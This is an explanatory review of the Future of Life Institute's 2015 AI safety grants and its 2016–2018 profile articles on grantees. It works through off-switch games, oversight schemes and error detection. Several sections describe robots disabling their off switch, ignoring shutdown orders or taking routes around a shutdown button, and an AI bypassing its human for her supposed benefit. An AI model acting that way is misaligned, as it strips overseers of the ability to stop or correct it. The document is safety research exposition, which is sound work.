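# The Future of Life Institute's website profiles of its 2015 AI safety grantees, 2016 to 2018

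## What did FLI fund in 2015, and what did it publish about the researchers?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a think tank that began work in 2014. It tries to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from large-scale risks. In 2015 it chose 37 teams to receive grants for research on keeping artificial intelligence safe and beneficial. Between 2016 and 2018 its website ran a series of articles, mostly interviews, that explained some of these projects to non-technical readers. The website also has reference pages on the grantees that list grant amounts, project descriptions and publications.

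### The call for proposals

In January 2015 FLI organised a conference in Puerto Rico, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", and issued an open letter asking for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The founders of Google's DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed the letter. Elon Musk then pledged $10 million. In a statement that FLI repeated in *$11M AI safety research program launched*, he said he did so because leading AI researchers were calling safety important and he agreed with them.

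FLI then called for proposals, aiming to distribute $6 million of Musk's donation as "project grants" and "center grants", according to the charity evaluator GiveWell's page *Future of Life Institute grant*. It received almost 300 applications from around the world. On 1 July 2015, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, announced the 37 teams that had passed what he called a "grueling expert review" in *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015). FLI planned to support them for up to three years, and most projects were to start by September. Daniel Dewey, the FLI programme officer who oversaw the grants, told Fortune (2015) that the research should lay the groundwork for systems that can work with humans in new ways.

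The announcement came out in the week a new Terminator film opened. Tegmark used the occasion to complain that the Terminator scenario distracts people from the real issues, so FLI was already worried about public understanding a year before the first article appeared.

### Why the totals differ

Readers will find at least three totals for the round. FLI's announcement gave "about $7 million". That fits the sources of the money: the $6 million that the call had set aside from Musk's donation, plus $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, comes to just under $7.2 million. Business Insider's *We now know how Elon Musk's $10 million donation will help ensure* likewise traced the $7 million to Musk and to an Open Philanthropy award of $1.2 million. The figure of $7.1 million that turns up elsewhere most likely describes the same plan to one more digit. (The "$11M" in the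 announcement's title is the whole programme, including $4 million that FLI held back for whichever areas later looked most promising.)

The lowest figure is $6.5 million for the same 37 recipients, from FLI's current page for the round, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. FLI gives no reason for the drop. The most likely reason is that the 2015 figures were recommendations and FLI paid the money out in stages. By the autumn of 2015 the teams had received only a little over $2 million, according to FLI's *FLI September, 2016 Newsletter* (2016). The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's team described its plans for a second year on the condition "if the grant is renewed" (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*). If a few renewals shrank or fell through, the total could easily have fallen from the $7 million planned to $6.5 million. The individual grant amounts on FLI's pages are labeled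 "Amount Recommended", so they may differ from what FLI paid.

### Who got the money

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, was to receive $1.5 million, more than a fifth of the planned total, to set up a research centre on AI strategy and policy shared between Oxford and Cambridge. Kaj Sotala's grant, at the low end, was $20,000. A typical project grant for an established professor was around $200,000, the amount awarded to Dietterich at Oregon State University, Vincent Conitzer at Duke and Daniel Weld at the University of Washington. Stefano Ermon at Stanford received $250,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's grant record, *Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents*. Michael Webb, a doctoral student at Stanford, received $76,318 to study the economic transition to AI.

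Four grants, totalling just under $450,000, paid for meetings and teaching. Wendell Wallach of Yale received $180,000 for workshops to bring together specialists who were often unaware of each other's work. Anna Salamon's Center for Applied Rationality received $111,757 to teach reasoning skills to AI researchers, and Jacob Steinhardt received $88,050 for a summer programme on a similar theme. Moshe Vardi of Rice University received $69,000 for a one-day summit in Washington on AI and the future of work. After these grants and the one for Bostrom's centre, roughly $5 million of the planned $7 million remained for research projects.

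Much of the technical research concerned machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules. Such software works well as long as new cases resemble the examples it learned from. *How AI Handles Uncertainty* (Davey, 2018) illustrates the danger when they don't, using an image detector that learns from daytime pictures and then has to work on a rainy night. Some teams worked on reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding or penalising what it does. Weld worried that such a system might do harm while pursuing its reward, and his team proposed giving it social norms that it would not knowingly break.

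Other projects addressed value alignment, the task of making an AI system's goals match what people want. Three of them, at Berkeley, Oxford and elsewhere, tried to let a system learn people's preferences by watching their behaviour. This is hard because an observer cannot easily tell which of a person's conflicting preferences is the real one. *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018) gives the example of people who want healthy food when they are relaxed but demand greasy food under stress.

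FLI funded teams that disagreed about how to make AI safe. One team set out to build toy agents that modify themselves only when they can prove the change is safe. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes this difficult. No sufficiently strong proof system can prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent system could "prove" any action safe, so an agent struggles to justify trusting its successor's proofs. The team wanted to implement some partial solutions that existed only on paper. The Swiss laboratory IDSIA, also funded in that round, thought this approach unpromising because proofs rest on idealised assumptions about the world. It proposed systems that make very small, reversible changes to themselves and keep the ones that experience supports.

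The policy projects were just as varied. Heather Roff studied how to keep AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control", and Peter Asaro asked who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm. Seth Baum planned to map the routes to superintelligent AI with fault trees, diagrams engineers use to trace how a failure could happen. Owen Cotton-Barratt modelled whether funding for safety research does more good when spent on near-term problems or on building capacity for distant ones.

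### Researcher pages and profile articles

FLI presented its grantees in two formats, which are easy to confuse because one often contains the other. A researcher page is a reference entry that lists the grantee's post, project title, recommended amount, project summary (usually a technical abstract for specialists), and the publications and workshops that resulted from the grant. These pages carry Revathi Kumar's byline. A profile article is a journalistic piece about one grantee's work, usually with interview quotations. It closes with a line identifying it as "part of a Future of Life series on the AI safety research grants" and thanking Musk and Open Philanthropy.

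The researcher pages are dated 30 September or 1 October 2016. The Future of Life Institute's category listing, *AI Researcher Profile*, has seventeen pages from 30 September, with surnames from Aiken to Selman. The pages for Steinhardt, Steunebrink, Vardi, Veloso, Wallach, Webb and Weld are all dated 1 October. Someone seems to have uploaded the pages in alphabetical order over two days. This fits the newsletter of 14 October, in which FLI announced that it had compiled a complete list of the researchers and their work.

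The dates on the pages do not show when the text was written. The clearest case is Kumar's *AI Researcher Daniel Weld* (2016), which is dated 1 October 2016 but includes the whole of an interview that FLI published separately almost a year later, on 27 September 2017, as Davey's *Explainable AI* (2017). Someone added the interview to the page later. The page on Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, is dated 30 September 2016 but contains an article from July 2018, Creighton's *Machine Reasoning and the Rise of Artificial General Intelligences* (2018).

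Dietterich's page is even more confusing because it puts text from 2016 and text from at least two years later under one date. In the interview, he discusses a result that his team presented at a 2018 machine learning conference, while the progress notes further down describe a paper in preparation for a 2017 conference. A reader who relied on the page's date would credit Dietterich with a theoretical guarantee well before his team announced it. The press release for the grant round, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), also has conflicting dates, with 28 October 2015 at the top and 1 July 2015 in the text. If an article has its own page, that page is the one to use for its date.

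### The authors

Staff at FLI, which had funded the research, wrote most of the articles about it. The Future of Life Institute's *Ariel Conn* says that Conn ran media and outreach for the institute from 2015 to 2019. She had studied English, physics and geophysics, and had worked in advertising, marketing and research. Tucker Davey, who wrote more of the confirmed articles than anyone else, had a background in philosophy and political science. The Future of Life Institute's *Tucker Davey* describes his job as AI messaging and nuclear safety, and mentions his interest in how best to convince policymakers and the public of the risks of advanced AI. Sarah Marquart and Jolene Creighton also wrote for the series.

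*The Evolution of AI* (2016), about Conitzer's attempt to program moral judgement, came from outside FLI. It first ran on the technology news site Futurism, and FLI republished it on 6 July 2016 under the byline "a guest blogger". It is the earliest piece to carry the series line, though FLI may have added the line later. An editor lightly revised the text for Conitzer's researcher page, changing "Alpha Go" to "Go" in a reference to computers beating people at the game and cutting a closing welcome to "the dawn of moral robots".

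### The articles

The table lists the articles for which a grantee and at least an approximate date are certain.

| Date | Author | Grantee | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2016 | Futurism | Vincent Conitzer | Teaching machines to make moral judgements |
| By 14 October 2016 | Ariel Conn | David Parkes | Incentives that make AI systems act for the common good |
| 13 March 2017 | Tucker Davey | Stefano Ermon | Reasoning with probabilities in self-driving cars |
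| 26 June 2017 | Tucker Davey | Katja Grace | Forecasting AI from the history of technology |
| 27 September 2017 | Davey | Daniel Weld | Systems that explain their decisions |
| 15 March 2018 | Davey | Brian Ziebart | Overconfidence in image detectors |
| 27 July 2018 | Creighton | Bart Selman | Machine reasoning and the pace of progress |
| 8 October 2018 | Davey | Owain Evans | Learning human values despite human biases |
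| 2018 or later | No byline | Thomas Dietterich | Recognising unfamiliar objects |
| 13 December 2018 | Jolene Creighton | André Platzer | Mathematical proofs of safety for cars and aircraft |

Platzer's row is the doubtful one. He was a 2015 grantee and has a researcher page, but *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World* (Creighton, 2018) mentions neither the grant nor the series. Two days before the Selman article appeared, FLI announced a second round of ten grants, worth $2 million, in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018). The series line gives no year, so it cannot by itself tie articles published after that announcement, including Selman's and Evans's, to the first round. However, both men had 2015 grants for the work their articles describe, which is enough to make the connection. A grantee's name in a title is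 weaker evidence, because *Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017) is about a conference and the AI principles that came out of it.

The series also included articles on Paul Christiano, Benjamin Rubinstein, Manuela Veloso, Stuart Russell and Michael Wellman, who are not in the table. The one on Wellman is probably "The Financial World of AI", dated 15 February 2017 in the Future of Life Institute's list of Davey's posts, *Tucker Davey*. There was also an interview with Ramana Kumar, in at least two parts, on self-referential reasoning in self-improving AI, the subject of the project on agents that trust only what they can prove. That makes 16 of the 37 grantees, counting Platzer, and there may be more.

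It is harder to say who was left out, because a researcher page without an article doesn't show that none was written. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owain Evans* goes straight from the abstract to the publications, although Davey wrote an article about him. Most of the sixteen are technical researchers. The main exception is Grace, whose AI Impacts project forecasts when and how AI will affect society.

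### Newsletters and translations

FLI also promoted the work by email. Its September 2016 newsletter opened with the grantees, reported that they had produced 45 scientific publications, and linked to the full list of researchers. A notice for Conn's article on Parkes, "Training Artificial Intelligence to Compromise", appeared directly below, with the title, her byline and one sentence from Parkes about aligning incentives. The rest of the issue covered nuclear weapons, Musk's plans for Mars and the regulation of biotechnology. FLI's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) gave the lower figure of 43 published papers, perhaps because it included only peer-reviewed ones. It also reported 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended.

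Four of the articles in the table link to translations. The article on Conitzer has a Chinese translation. Davey's interviews with Ziebart and Evans have Russian translations, as does the interview with Grace, *Using History to Chart the Future of AI* (Davey, 2017). The articles on Weld and Selman do not link to translations, and neither does the one on Ermon, *How Self-Driving Cars Use Probability* (Davey, 2017).

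## How did the articles explain research on giving AI the right goals?

Five of the articles concern the goals people give AI systems. Stuart Russell, Owain Evans and Vincent Conitzer studied how a machine could learn what people value. Paul Christiano studied how people could supervise machines more capable than themselves, and David Parkes studied groups of machines whose goals conflict.

### Learning what a person wants

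*Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016), the article on Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, opens with a Roomba vacuum cleaner smearing a kitten's mess across the living room. The Roomba has no goals and only follows a procedure. The article then imagines a cleverer household robot of the late 2020s. Its owner, who has forgotten to buy meat, asks for a high-protein dinner, and the robot cooks the cat because nobody has told it that a cat is worth more as a pet than as food. Russell compares the problem to the story of King Midas, whose wish for everything he touched to turn to gold was granted literally.

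Russell proposes that robots learn what people want, instead of having designers try to write the goal down. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a robot play a game in the economist's sense of a decision problem with more than one decision-maker. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. The person knows what she wants, but the robot starts with only a set of possibilities and a probability for each. In Conn's example, a robot observes someone's morning routine, works out that coffee matters to her, and makes it before she asks.

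The paper behind this passage, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL) by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), also uses coffee as an example, but to show why it isn't enough for a robot to watch people. An older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers people's goals from their behaviour by assuming they act as efficiently as possible. But someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where she keeps the spare coffee or what to do about a pot left too long on the hot plate. In CIRL she benefits from whatever the robot learns, so she has a reason to go out of her way to teach it.

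In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. She values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she thought only of her own output, she would make two paperclips. The robot would learn that she prefers paperclips, but not by how much, and would make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.04 on her own work, but the robot can infer that she likes the two about equally, and it makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

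Conn left out the teaching. She wrote that the robot learns by "watching", which describes the older technique better than it describes CIRL. A joke near the end of her article is more accurate because it includes the kind of back-and-forth that CIRL adds. Russell imagines Midas's robot asking "Are you sure?" and suggesting a magic word for the objects he really wants in gold.

A large part of the funded project is also missing from the explanation. The technical abstract in Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, includes the limits on how much people and machines can compute. For example, people haven't cured cancer, but a robot shouldn't conclude from this that they don't care about it. The robot has limits too, since the longer it takes to work out the best action, the less time it has to help.

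### The off switch

Conn also reported a new result from Russell's group, that a robot with a fixed objective will disable its off switch, while a robot that is uncertain about its objective has an incentive to leave the switch alone. The result comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which lists FLI among its funders. In the game, the robot can act at once and bypass the person, announce its plan and wait for the person's decision, or switch itself off.

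For example, a robot's action might be worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Only the person knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does better if it doesn't disable its off switch, even though the action is probably good.

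Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is then worth 6 × (1 − e) − 4 × e, or 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once only when e is below 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

They also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

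Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, and E[π′] is how steeply, on average, that probability rises as the action gets better. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is very uncertain and the person is good at telling helpful actions from harmful ones. It is less worthwhile when the robot is already confident that the action is helpful or that it is harmful, and she is likely to overrule it.

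Conn's statement about fixed objectives has an exception when the person overseeing the robot is perfectly rational. Suppose the robot is certain that an action is worth 2. A perfectly rational person would let it proceed, so waiting is also worth 2, and the robot has no reason to disable the switch or to protect it. If the person would stop the action by mistake with probability e, waiting is worth 2 × (1 − e), and the robot gains by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the exception in their abstract, though Conn may have seen an earlier version. Since nobody is perfectly rational, Conn's claim is close to right in practice.

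More important, she leaves out the other half of the result, which concerns human error. A reader would conclude that uncertainty keeps the switch working, but in the example above, a human error rate of 40% is enough to undo this effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Engineers can make it more uncertain to keep it deferential, but it then becomes less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

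### The main objection to the off-switch result

The off-switch result assumes that the robot's programming is correct, but people most need an off switch when it isn't. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this objection with a series of small games. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ instead.

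The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever θ is. It also ignores an order to shut down. The robot is uncertain about θ, as it should be under the theory, but this doesn't help because no value of θ would change its choice. The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of cases, which makes the average loss 2.5. The person can never gain more than 2, so on average she is worse off using the robot.

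Carey then tried some repairs:

- If engineers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the person can ask for the safe action and shut down a robot that disobeys. She then gains 0.9 on average. But if the robot can reach its goal by a route where the button doesn't work, the faulty version takes that route.
- If they give the robot a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when nothing is wrong with it.
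- If they compensate it for exactly what it would lose by shutting down, the repair works as long as avoiding the button costs the robot something. It fails if avoidance brings even a small benefit, such as spare parts from the button.

Carey wanted a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately from the rest of the system. He thought such a system was feasible within CIRL.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains the reply that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, so Carey's examples did not lead people to abandon CIRL. ("Corrigibility" means letting people correct or stop a system.) The reply is true but seems to miss his point. An off switch is a backup, and a backup that breaks whenever the reward function is wrong is much less useful than one that depends on a few lines of code.

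Later work found trouble even for robots with no bugs. Russell was a co-author of Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, in which the person and the AI each have information that the other lacks. In one example, an AI has some code for deleting files. The person knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the AI knows which of the two the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely:

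| | Code for old system | Code for new system |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | +3 | −5 |
| **New system** | −1 | +5 |

The person can't see which code the AI has. If the AI always asks first, her best policy is to agree only when she has the new system, and the average payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the AI runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So an AI that serves a perfectly rational person will sometimes bypass her, for her own benefit. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information can make the AI defer less.

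Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI might not defer because it might not value learning, or might not be certain of learning what people actually prefer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted that a robot with another source of information could disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of such a source as a third condition for the result, alongside well-judged uncertainty and a reasonably rational human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes a proof that a robot serving an imperfectly rational person will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. Conn was right to stress uncertainty, but uncertainty isn't sufficient.

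### People who don't act on their values

Russell's robot can learn what people want only if their behaviour reveals it, at least roughly. The article on Evans, then a researcher at Oxford, explains that behaviour often doesn't. In one example, someone promises to clean the house but goes to a party after a last-minute invitation. Evans asks whether this shows a bias or a real preference for living in the moment. Some biases are regular enough for a machine to learn, and Davey gives the example of people who plan in the evening to exercise at dawn but then stay in bed.

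Davey left out the experiments. According to the Future of Life Institute's page on Evans, his team tested an algorithm on simulated agents that procrastinated or held false beliefs, and it accurately recovered their preferences. The team also asked hundreds of people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge the same kind of behaviour, and these people reached conclusions similar to the algorithm's. An algorithm that assumed perfect planning could make arbitrarily large errors. These results are more encouraging than the article, in which Evans stresses the problem's difficulty, but the two are compatible because the researchers had built the relevant biases into the algorithm's model of people. In the party example, nobody knows which bias to build in, or whether there is one.

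Conitzer's team at Duke planned to ask people to judge moral dilemmas, rather than infer their values from behaviour, and to use machine learning to find the pattern in their decisions. The article by Futurism opens with a dilemma in which a child on a bicycle swerves in front of a car, and the car can hit the child, another car or a tree. Conitzer warned that the same exercise a hundred years earlier would have produced a more racist and sexist machine.

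Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*, reports an early result. The best program from Conitzer's team predicted people's moral ratings on a five-point scale 55% of the time, against 20% for random guessing. This comparison probably makes the program look better than it was, because if people chose some ratings much more often than others, always guessing the most common rating would also beat 20%. The team was also trying to define what it means to act ethically in game theory, but Kumar mentions this only in a confusing quotation.

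### Supervising a machine that knows more than its supervisors

Evans and Conitzer could compare a machine's output with human judgement, but Christiano, a doctoral student at Berkeley when FLI interviewed him, was interested in machines whose decisions people can't judge. Davey (2016) starts *Supervising AI Growth* with the example of Siri, Apple's phone assistant, whose mistakes are easy to understand. If a machine understood the world better than people do, its mistakes would be much harder to spot.

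Even before that point, a person might need hours to evaluate a decision that a machine made in a second. Christiano's first step is to ask people only about the decisions where their answers would teach the machine most. Suppose a phone pings its owner about a calendar event during a call, and it has never done anything similar. It sends a record of the decision to an evaluator, perhaps at Google, who asks the owner how he felt about the interruption. The phone then uses the answer in similar cases.

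This stops working once the phone understands the consequences of interruptions better than its owner, who may be annoyed by a notification that helped him. Christiano proposes that people then get help from other machines. A less capable System 1 helps them evaluate a more capable System 2, which they then use to train System 3. People oversee the process but do less of the work at each step.

Davey barely explains why a weaker machine could judge a stronger one, saying only that System 1 can process a great deal of information quickly. The later article on Evans explains this better, describing a method that Christiano invented and named "amplification". A person uses AI systems to think a question through more deeply, ideally in steps small enough for people to follow. The judge is then a person with machine assistants and more time. Evans cautions that people often rely on intuition,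 which is hard to break into steps.

Christiano worried that the machines might stray from human values as the chain grew longer, until "it's effectively just one machine evaluating another machine's behavior". He compared such a machine to a large organisation whose work is too complex for any member to understand, and which may end up pursuing goals its members wouldn't like. Small risks add up along a chain. If each new system had a 5% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that its predecessor missed, the chance of at least one in ten generations would be about 40%.

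The project that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) funded had a different emphasis. FLI's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) describes a plan in which a machine would act on its own, guided by what a human operator would have done if involved. *Human in the counterfactual loop*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes a way to do this by giving each decision a small chance of involving a person. If a machine makes 10,000 decisions a day and refers one in a thousand to a person, she sees about ten. She can spend an hour on each, and the machine has to predict her verdict on the rest.

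Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, another copy of the essay, explains the appeal using the example of a machine that trades assets. A simple rule, such as buying whatever will probably cost more tomorrow, could lead it to buy an asset that is frozen, illegal or unethical. A person would notice such problems without having listed them in advance.

Davey's article doesn't mention the essay's idea of picking decisions at random for a person to review. The phone in the article consults people when it is unsure, but random selection may also show them a decision that the machine is confidently wrong about. Christiano's project summary describes two problems. The first is that the machine may predict the operator wrongly, and the second is that the operator may need help to judge very complex matters. The article is almost entirely about the second.

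Researchers now call this field scalable oversight, and it remains an open research area. Christiano's *Publications* shows his move towards experiments, including a 2021 paper on training a model with human feedback to summarise whole books. Another approach is debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, includes debate in its alignment research agenda and recommends two papers from 2025.

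### Many machines with many owners

Parkes, an economist and computer scientist at Harvard, studied systems made up of several AIs and wanted to know how to reward each AI so that the whole system behaves well. *Training Artificial Intelligence to Compromise* (Conn, 2016) gives the example of a self-driving car about to turn left across oncoming traffic. One AI steers, another controls the speed, others detect obstacles, and another communicates with nearby vehicles. Each has its own goal, and together they have to make the turn without a crash.

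Conn explains reinforcement learning using the examples of gold stars and dog treats. She also describes a video game with no points or levels, in which a player might eventually win without knowing which moves had helped. Parkes applied mechanism design to systems of several AIs. In this branch of economics, researchers design rules under which self-interested agents produce a good overall result. Conn calls it "inverse game theory", because game theorists usually start with the rules and work out what the players will do.

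Here is a small example of the idea, since the article doesn't work through one. Two agents, A and B, can each take an action that adds 3 to their own payoff and subtracts 5 from the other's. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B acts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | −2, −2 | 3, −5 |
| **A holds back** | −5, 3 | 0, 0 |

A and B each gain 3 by acting, whatever the other does, so both act and the total is −4. Under a rule that charges each agent 5 for the harm its action causes, acting changes an agent's payoff by 3 − 5 = −2. The agents are still selfish, but now neither acts, and the total is 0.

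Several cars from rival companies at one junction would have been a better example than a single car, because one manufacturer can set the goals of all a car's parts. If the braking and steering systems conflict, an engineer can give them a shared objective. It may still be hard to work out how much each part contributed to a good turn, but the parts don't have separate owners with their own interests. The technical abstract in Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher David Parkes*, describes a harder problem, with a "massive number of AIs" that belong to different firms, individuals and governments. The rules between these AIs matter because no single engineer can rewrite all their goals.

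Conn also writes that mechanism design requires "some sort of mechanism or manager" over the whole system, which Parkes's AIs would lack. In the two-agent example, somebody has to measure the harm and enforce the charge. Parkes planned a paper on "reward transfer" mechanisms, which suggests that agents might pay each other. If each agent paid its 5 to the agent it harmed, neither would act, just as before, and no central fund would be needed.

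But these payments depend on honest reports. An agent that loses only 1 from the other's action could claim to lose 2.9. The other would still gain 0.1 by acting, and the one exaggerating would make a net gain of 1.9. Truthful reports, though, may reveal private information about the agents' owners. Privacy is as prominent as incentives in the abstract, and both publications on Kumar's page are about differential privacy, a way of adding randomness to results so that they reveal very little about any one person. Conn's article doesn't mention privacy.

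Parkes later worked on mechanisms for human societies as well. He co-wrote *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), on using AI to design rules for setting prices and taxes and counting votes. UK AISI now lists mechanism design as an alignment research area, for cases where an AI system may have capabilities that its developers didn't anticipate.

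## How did the articles explain research on errors, attacks and social risks?

An AI system with the right goals can still do harm if it misinterprets its surroundings. Daniel Weld, Brian Ziebart and Thomas Dietterich worked on the problem of systems that don't detect their own mistakes. Weld and Manuela Veloso also wanted machines to explain what they do, while Benjamin Rubinstein studied how attackers fool them. The articles on Michael Wellman, Peter Asaro and Heather Roff covered markets, law and war. FLI covered weapons in November 2016, before most of the articles on technical errors, so the series did not shift from technical to social risks over time.

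### Mistakes that a system doesn't notice

In his interview with Weld, Davey distinguishes "known unknowns" from "unknown unknowns". A known unknown is a case where the system detects its own uncertainty, so its designers can program it to ask a person. An unknown unknown is a case that the system gets wrong with high confidence. Davey gives the example of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, trained only on pictures of brown and black dogs. It may classify a picture of a white dog as "not a dog" with such high confidence that nothing prompts it to ask for help.

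*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) had already used white dogs as an example, and it explains why active learning, a common remedy, fails. In active learning, people typically label the cases that a system is least sure about, so they miss cases like the white dog. The paper proposes a search that uses a person's feedback on earlier cases to decide where to look next, much as a gambler tries several slot machines and then puts more coins into the ones that pay.

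Davey mentions only that Weld's team was developing techniques to find such cases. In 2018, Weld and Gagan Bansal published one that scores a search higher when the errors it finds resemble many other cases. To calculate the score, they multiply the system's confidence on each test case by that case's similarity to the nearest error found so far, and add up the results.

Suppose a system is 90% confident about ten nearly identical pictures of white dogs and five nearly identical pictures of dogs in hats, and that similarity is 1 within each group and 0 between them. Finding the first white dog adds 10 × 0.9 = 9 points. A second white dog would add nothing, but a dog in a hat would add 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, so the search moves on to the dogs in hats.

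*Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) reports that a search that checked the least certain predictions first did better on this score than Bansal and Weld's method, on the four datasets they had released. Unknown unknowns are cases where the system is confident, so a score that favours uncertain predictions probably doesn't measure how well a method finds them.

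Ziebart, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, tried to make image detectors less overconfident. These programs draw a box around each object and label it. In Davey's rainy-night example, the detector's accuracy falls from 80% to 40%, but its confidence doesn't fall. Ziebart pointed out that the correct box is often a matter of opinion. Ten people asked to draw a box around a man half hidden inside a car would probably draw ten different boxes. He trained his detectors on this kind of disagreement so that they would account for ambiguity.

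On one task using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, his method performed over 16% better than the best rival technique for adding variety to the training data. Davey concludes that such systems cope better with situations their training didn't cover. The result doesn't fully support that conclusion, because better performance on a benchmark doesn't show that a detector becomes less confident when it is wrong.

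### A guarantee for unfamiliar objects

Dietterich's team at Oregon State worked on what he calls the "open category problem". A classifier trained on a thousand kinds of object will assign every object it is given to one of the thousand, even if the object belongs to none of them. The team gave each object an anomaly score, which measures how unusual it looks, and set an alarm to go off when the score passed a threshold. They wanted the alarm to catch, for example, 99% of unfamiliar objects, which the article calls "aliens", but nobody has a labelled collection of every possible alien to test it on.

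The interview on Kumar's page outlines a solution that requires a large unlabelled sample of real-world objects and an estimate of how many are aliens. Suppose the sample has 1,000 objects, including an estimated 100 aliens, and the training data shows that 5% of familiar objects score above a certain threshold. About 45 of the 900 familiar objects in the sample should then score above it. If 144 objects do, the other 99 must be aliens, so the team can work out that the threshold catches 99% of the aliens without knowing which objects they are.

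The article clearly states that the estimate must not be too low, which is unusual care for a piece aimed at general readers. If the team guessed 50 aliens when there were really 100, it would expect 0.05 × 950 = 47.5 false alarms. It would then accept a threshold that produced 97 alarms, believing that 49.5 of them were aliens, or 99% of 50. In fact, about 45 would be familiar objects and only 52 would be aliens, out of 100. An estimate that is too high keeps the guarantee but causes more false alarms.

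The article leaves out the team's early failures, which are the best evidence that the problem was real. The progress notes on Kumar's page describe tests of conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of plausible labels and can return an empty set when none fits. The method worked well on familiar classes, but the notes describe the results on new classes as "terrible". On these classes, a program built from many decision trees became more confident in its wrong answers as its training data grew. The team saw a similar effect when it trained a neural network on ordinary photographs and tested it on characters from the video game NetHack.

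Dietterich uses "unknown unknown" more broadly than Weld does. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017) applies the term to any aspect of the world that a system's models leave out, whether or not the system has made a confident mistake.

Even a system that always detects unfamiliar situations still needs a way to respond to them. Dietterich suggests that "removing energy from the system is a good idea", so a car that encounters an unfamiliar object might slow down and pull over. But if the object is a blanket of snow on an icy road, braking could cause a collision with the car behind. He planned to have systems look several steps ahead and ask for help before they reached an unfamiliar situation.

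### Asking a system to explain itself

Weld thought once people had found a confident error, they would want to know why the system made it. Davey gives the example of a program that recognises a toucan and, when asked why, points to the bird's huge, colourful bill. Weld also wanted a second AI to examine a finished system, such as a doctor's diagnostic software, and learn where it was likely to fail. The doctor could then ask the second AI about the software's blind spots.

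He proposed that a system should ask a person before carrying out a novel plan. For example, it could take actions 1 to 3 if it had often seen people take them, but it should check first if it found a clever way to reach its goal with the rarely used action 5. Over time, it would learn which actions need approval. This rule can fail when a common action is dangerous in an unusual setting, as braking is on Dietterich's icy road, because a system that looked only at how rare an action was would not ask.

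Weld (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, written with Bansal, has a better example than the toucan of why explanations matter for safety. Researchers had trained a model to predict a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. It has the form

y = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here y is the predicted risk (on a scale called log odds), β₀ is a starting value, and each x is a fact about the patient, such as age. Each fⱼ shows how one fact raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts. Doctors can inspect every term separately.

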